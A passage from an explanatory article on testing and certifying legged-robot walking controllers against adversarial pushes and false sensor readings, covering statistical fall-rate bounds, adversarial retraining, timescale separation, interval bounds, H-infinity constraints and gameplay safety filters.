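$$p=1-0.05^{1/1000}\approx 0.0030.$$

After 1,000 trials without a fall, a tester can say with 95% confidence that the fall rate is below about 0.3%, because at any higher rate the chance of seeing no falls would have been less than 5%. As a rule of thumb, the bound after a run with no falls is 3 divided by the number of trials. Lowering the bound to one in a million would therefore take about three million trials without a fall. At 20 seconds each, that is nearly two years of continuous walking, although a simulator running thousands of robots at once could do it in hours.

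The bound holds only for disturbances drawn the same way as those in the test. Shi and colleagues' minimal controller never fell in 1,000 trials of standard pushes, yet a learned attacker with the same force limits toppled it every time. Both results are possible because random pushes can miss a weakness that an attacker learns to exploit. Suppose a robot is pushed left or right 50 times a second, and only one of the $2^{50}$ possible one-second sequences makes it fall. Random pushes would produce that sequence in about one in a trillion 20-second runs, while an attacker that has learned it uses it in every run.

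Nguyen and colleagues make the same point about statistical guarantees in general, which assume that the test conditions represent those the robot will meet in use. This is difficult to ensure for a robot that will work in places where nobody has tested it.

Tests with preset pushes are still used. *Learning Structured Locomotion References for Optimization-Based Whole-Body Control* (Banuş, Saranlı and Ankaralı, 2026) reports a trained quadruped controller that survived 77.29% of a grid of disturbances on average, compared with 50.35% for a model-based controller. The comparison is fair because both controllers faced the same grid. But the grid isn't a random sample, and an average over it doesn't limit how badly a controller could do in the worst case.

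The same arithmetic applies to attackers. If researchers train $n$ attackers independently with one method and all of them fail, they can be 95% confident that the next one would succeed with probability at most $1-0.05^{1/n}$. For one failed attacker this bound is 95%, which is almost useless. It falls to 45% after five failures and 5% after 59. The bound applies only to attackers trained with that method. If the method can't find attacks that depend on precise timing, all 59 attackers can fail even though such an attack would topple the controller.

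### Does repeating the cycle converge?

Retraining can repair one weakness while creating another, so even many rounds may not remove every weakness that attackers could find. In rock-paper-scissors, the standard example, a player who switches from rock to scissors to beat paper can then be beaten by rock.

Suppose the controller and attacker play rock-paper-scissors, and the controller always plays rock. The attacker learns to play paper, so the controller retrains and switches to scissors. A new attacker then learns to play rock, the controller switches to paper, the next attacker learns to play scissors, and the controller returns to rock. Each retrained controller always beats the attacker it trained against but always loses to the next one. After three rounds of retraining, the controller is as easy to beat as it was at the start. The only strategy that no attacker can exploit is to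 choose each move at random with equal probability, and the controller never reaches it by switching to the best response to each new attacker.

Retraining a walking controller need not lead to cycling as it can in rock-paper-scissors. A player of that game commits to a move before learning the opponent's, whereas a robot can sense which way a push is tipping it and respond differently to each side. Shi and colleagues' second round of finetuning made their minimal controller more resistant to pushes from both left and right, with no sign of cycling. Sensor attacks make walking more like rock-paper-scissors. An attacker can falsify the tilt reading if the controller trusts it, but if the controller learns to ignore the reading, it can't correct properly when an attacker that also has pushes tips the robot. Retraining might move the controller back and forth between trusting the reading too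 much and ignoring it.

### A slow controller and a fast attacker

*Rethinking Adversarial Policies* (Liu, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2023) compares five training methods on rock-paper-scissors. In four, both players learned at the same pace, either by small adjustments or by full best responses, taken in turns or at the same time. None reached low exploitability. In the fifth, which Liu and colleagues call *timescale separation*, the attacker found its full best response, then the controller took one small step. This method brought exploitability close to zero.

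To see why it helps, suppose the controller plays rock 50% of the time, paper 30% and scissors 20%. A win is worth 1 point and a loss −1. After each best response from the attacker, the controller shifts 10 percentage points from the move that loses to that response to the move that beats it.

| Controller's steps so far | Rock | Paper | Scissors | Attacker's best response | Attacker's average gain |
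|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.2 | Paper | 0.3 |
| 1 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.3 | Paper | 0.1 |
| 2 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.4 | Rock | 0.1 |
| 3 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.3 | Scissors | 0.1 |

A controller that switched entirely to scissors after the first attack would have lost every game to the next attacker. If it changes its strategy in small steps instead, its average loss falls to 0.1 and stays there. It still cycles, but close to the safe strategy, and smaller steps would bring it closer.

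Liu and colleagues proved that this works for a much larger class of games. After $T$ rounds,

$$\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\text{Expl}(\pi_t)\ \le\ \min_{\pi}\text{Expl}(\pi)+\delta.$$

Liu and colleagues measure exploitability by the lowest return rather than by falls. By that measure, the controllers produced during training are on average within $\delta$ of the most robust controller possible. The number of rounds grows with $1/\delta^2$, so halving $\delta$ takes four times as many. Computing a full best response in every round takes a lot of computation, so they also analysed a version in which both players take small steps but the attacker's are much larger. The controller's step size shrinks with $\delta^8$ and the attacker's with $\delta^4$. For $\delta=0.1$, leaving constants aside, the attacker's steps are 10,000 times as large.

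The theorem's assumptions are a poor match for neural walking controllers:

- **Finite tables.** The game has a finite number of states and actions, and the controller stores a separate set of probabilities for each state. Shi and colleagues' minimal controller receives 48 continuous numbers. Ten levels for each would give $10^{48}$ states. A network also shares its weights between states, so a correction in one changes its behaviour in others.
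- **Known states.** Both players receive the true state. That suits pushes but not false sensor readings.
- **Opposed rewards.** The attacker wants exactly what the controller doesn't. Shi and colleagues' zero-sum attacker never made the robot fall, so a controller with the best worst-case return may not be the one that falls least.
- **Varied starts.** A quantity called the mismatch coefficient compares how often the robot visits each state with how often runs begin there. It has to be finite. If every run begins with the robot upright, and play under a best response includes stumbles, it is infinite. Starting some runs in the middle of a stumble would help.

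The theorem also concerns an average over all the controllers from training, while a laboratory usually installs the last one. Liu and colleagues say that known techniques can extend the result to the last controller. More fundamentally, even the most robust controller may not be robust enough. If some allowed push topples every possible controller, the robot will still fall even if training converges perfectly.

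Liu and colleagues tested the method in Kuhn poker, a three-card game, and in RoboSumo, where simulated legged robots wrestle. In RoboSumo they trained a new PPO attacker against each finished controller. These attackers scored lower against the controller trained with timescale separation than against those trained with self-play, fictitious play (training against an opponent's average past behaviour) or ordinary adversarial training. This is good evidence that timescale separation helps outside the theorem's assumptions, although each score is only a lower bound on exploitability. Zhang and colleagues gave their humanoid's controller and its attacker 100 updates each per turn. Giving the attacker many more would be a simple test of the idea on a walking robot.

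A second result by Liu and colleagues is a valid guarantee that can be useless in practice. If an attacker takes over the opponent with probability $\epsilon$ at each step, and rewards lie between 0 and 1, the attacker can reduce the controller's expected return by at most $2\epsilon/(1-\gamma)^2$. With a discount factor $\gamma$ of 0.99, that is $20{,}000\,\epsilon$. The highest possible return is 100, so the bound is informative only when $\epsilon$ is below 0.5%.

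### Certified bounds on a network's outputs

Some methods replace the search for attacks with a proof that covers all of them. Given a reading $s$ and a limit $\epsilon$ on its errors, they calculate a range that must contain the network's output:

$$\underline{\pi}(s)\ \le\ \pi(\tilde{s})\ \le\ \overline{\pi}(s)\qquad\text{for every }\tilde{s}\text{ with }\|\tilde{s}-s\|_\infty\le\epsilon$$

Andam and colleagues name two well-known ways to do this, interval bound propagation and CROWN. Interval bound propagation carries a lowest and a highest value through the network. For example, if a unit doubles an input between 0.4 and 0.6 and subtracts another between 0.2 and 0.4, the result must lie between 0.4 and 1.0. Repeating this for every unit gives a range for each joint command.

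Interval arithmetic always gives a valid range, but the range can be much too wide. Suppose two units both pass on the same input, which lies between 0.4 and 0.6, and the next layer subtracts one from the other. The difference is always 0, but interval arithmetic treats the two units as unrelated and returns a range from −0.2 to 0.2. CROWN keeps track of how each unit depends on the inputs, which removes some of the excess width.

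Even an exact range would cover only a single control step. We might know from it that a false tilt reading can shift a knee's target by at most 0.02 radians, but not that the robot stays up if the attacker shifts the target at every step. If a deviation grew by 10% at each control step, it would be more than 100 times larger after 50 steps, or one second of walking. A proof that the robot won't fall would have to track its body through all those steps, including every contact between a foot and the ground.

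Radial and WocaR-RL, two of the defences that collapsed in the benchmark by Andam and colleagues, use such bounds in their training objectives. The bounds were mathematically valid, but a low training loss doesn't certify the finished controller over a whole run.

Liu and colleagues list other certified defences, including several based on randomized smoothing, which adds random noise to a controller's inputs so that small errors can't change its behaviour much. Most of these defences cover only errors in the inputs, so their guarantees don't apply to a shove to the body.

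*Robust Locomotion Policy with Adaptive Lipschitz Constraint for Legged Robots* describes a controller, used on real quadrupeds, whose design limits its Lipschitz constant, the same measure of sensitivity that Shi and colleagues penalized in their attacker. A second network adjusts the limit to balance robustness against agility. The controller followed speed commands better than existing methods and crossed difficult terrain more often. These results measure performance, and the constraint does not rule out falls. It limits how sharply the controller reacts, but a controller can also fall by reacting too little to a real stumble.

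### H-infinity constraints

H-infinity control comes from classical control theory. It limits the ratio between the size of the error $z$ that a disturbance causes and the size of the disturbance $w$:

$$\sup_{w\ne 0}\frac{\|z\|_2}{\|w\|_2}<\eta$$

The supremum covers every disturbance, so for a system whose equations are known, this is a real guarantee.

*Learning H-Infinity Locomotion Control* adapts the idea to a quadruped that trains against a network producing pushes. The cost $C_t$ is the amount by which the robot's task reward falls short of its maximum, and $d_t$ is the push. The theorem requires, in every state that the robot visits,

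$$C_t-\eta\|d_t\|\ <\ \mathbb{E}\big[V(s_t)-V(s_{t+1})\big],$$

where $V$ is a second network's estimate of future cost. The constraint is looser when the robot moves to a better state, because recovering from a push takes several steps. Over a long walk, the $V$ terms cancel from one step to the next. What remains is that the average cost stays below $\eta$ times the average force. With $\eta=0.01$ per newton and pushes averaging 50 N, the robot would lose less than 0.5 points of reward per step on average.

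A robot can fall and still satisfy a constraint on its average cost. Suppose the cost is 0.1 per step for 950 steps and 2 per step for the 50 steps that the robot spends on its side. The total is 195, well under the 500 that the constraint allows over 1,000 steps.

The theorem also assumes that the inequality holds in every visited state, while training enforces it only on average over a batch of practice. The learned version also loses the most valuable part of the classical guarantee, because the practice includes only the attacker's own pushes. It is still useful for stabilizing training. *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning with Dissipation Inequation Constraint*, which also draws on H-infinity theory, explains that when a system is hard to stabilize, learning a powerful attacker is easier than learning a stable controller, and an attacker that is too strong can even make the controller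 less robust.

The experiments support this explanation. The researchers trained four controllers for 5,000 rounds each: one with the constraint, one with a learned attacker, one with both, and one with neither. They limited all forces to 100 N. The controller trained with only the attacker fell immediately under ordinary random pushes on all three terrains.

They then ran a proper re-attack, freezing all four controllers and training a new attacker from scratch against each for 500 rounds. The controller trained with both the attacker and the constraint withstood its new attacker many times on all three terrains, and did best on slopes and irregular ground. The other three failed the first time they met their new attackers.

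This is one of the few re-attacks on a walking controller in which the hardened version clearly did better than comparable ones. It is still a moderate test. The new attackers were trained by the same process as the original one, which penalizes force and so favors gentle pushes. An attacker rewarded only for falls might have done more damage. The team ran each test 32 times. Even with no falls, 32 runs would bound the fall rate at only about 9%, and only for that attacker.

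The physical robot coped with disturbances that its attacker had never produced. Videos from *Learning H-Infinity Locomotion Control* show a 5-kg ball hitting the robot as it stands, an adult dragging it by one leg on the stairs, and the robot walking across a greased surface. These trials are encouraging, but nobody timed the impacts to exploit the controller's weaknesses.

### Safety filters with a learned opponent

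A safety filter overrides a walking controller when it predicts that an action could lead to a failure. The most rigorous filters calculate the worst disturbance and the best response for every state on a grid. They work for systems with five or six state variables. At ten grid points per variable, six variables need a million points. Nguyen and colleagues describe their quadruped with 36 variables, which would need $10^{36}$ points.

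In *ISAACS*, Hsu, Nguyen and Fisac (2023) use learning to avoid the grid. They train a safety controller against a network that chooses the worst disturbances it can find, and rank versions of both by playing them against each other. They don't trust the result, so a filter runs before each action while the robot is operating.

1. Simulate the proposed action, followed by the learned safety controller.
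2. Calculate a region around that path that contains every state the robot could reach under any allowed disturbance.
3. Allow the action if the region contains no failure. Otherwise, keep to the last safe plan that passed this check.

The certificate comes from the calculated regions, so it holds even if the learned attacker was weak, provided that the model of the robot is accurate and the limit on the disturbances is correct. The regions also have to be larger than necessary, which makes the filter intervene far more often than an ideal one would. Hsu and colleagues tested the filter on an autonomous car, whose movements are much simpler to calculate than those of a robot that keeps making and breaking contact with the ground.

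For walking robots, Nguyen and colleagues replaced the region with a single simulated match between the learned safety controller and the learned attacker, starting with the proposed action. The filter allows the action if the simulated robot reaches a stable stance within a set time without falling. On two real quadrupeds, the filter was effective against tugging and on terrain that the simulator didn't include.

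In theory, one simulated match is enough, because a controller that beats the worst possible opponent also beats all the others. But if the learned opponent isn't the worst possible one, a robot might win the match and then fall to a tug that the opponent had never discovered. The robot's own software now has the same lower-bound problem as the laboratory test. Nguyen and colleagues acknowledge that learned safety controllers are approximate and have no formal guarantees.

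Later filters have the same problem. The 2026 barrier-function filter kept a simulated Unitree Go2 safe in all 50 runs. This puts its failure rate below about 6%, with 95% confidence, but only against the one attacker tested.

Gameplay filters also rely on an accurate estimate of the robot's state. Nguyen and colleagues suggest treating moderate errors as extra disturbances and leave larger ones to other methods. A false tilt reading would reach both the filter and the controller, so the simulated match would begin from a position the robot isn't in.
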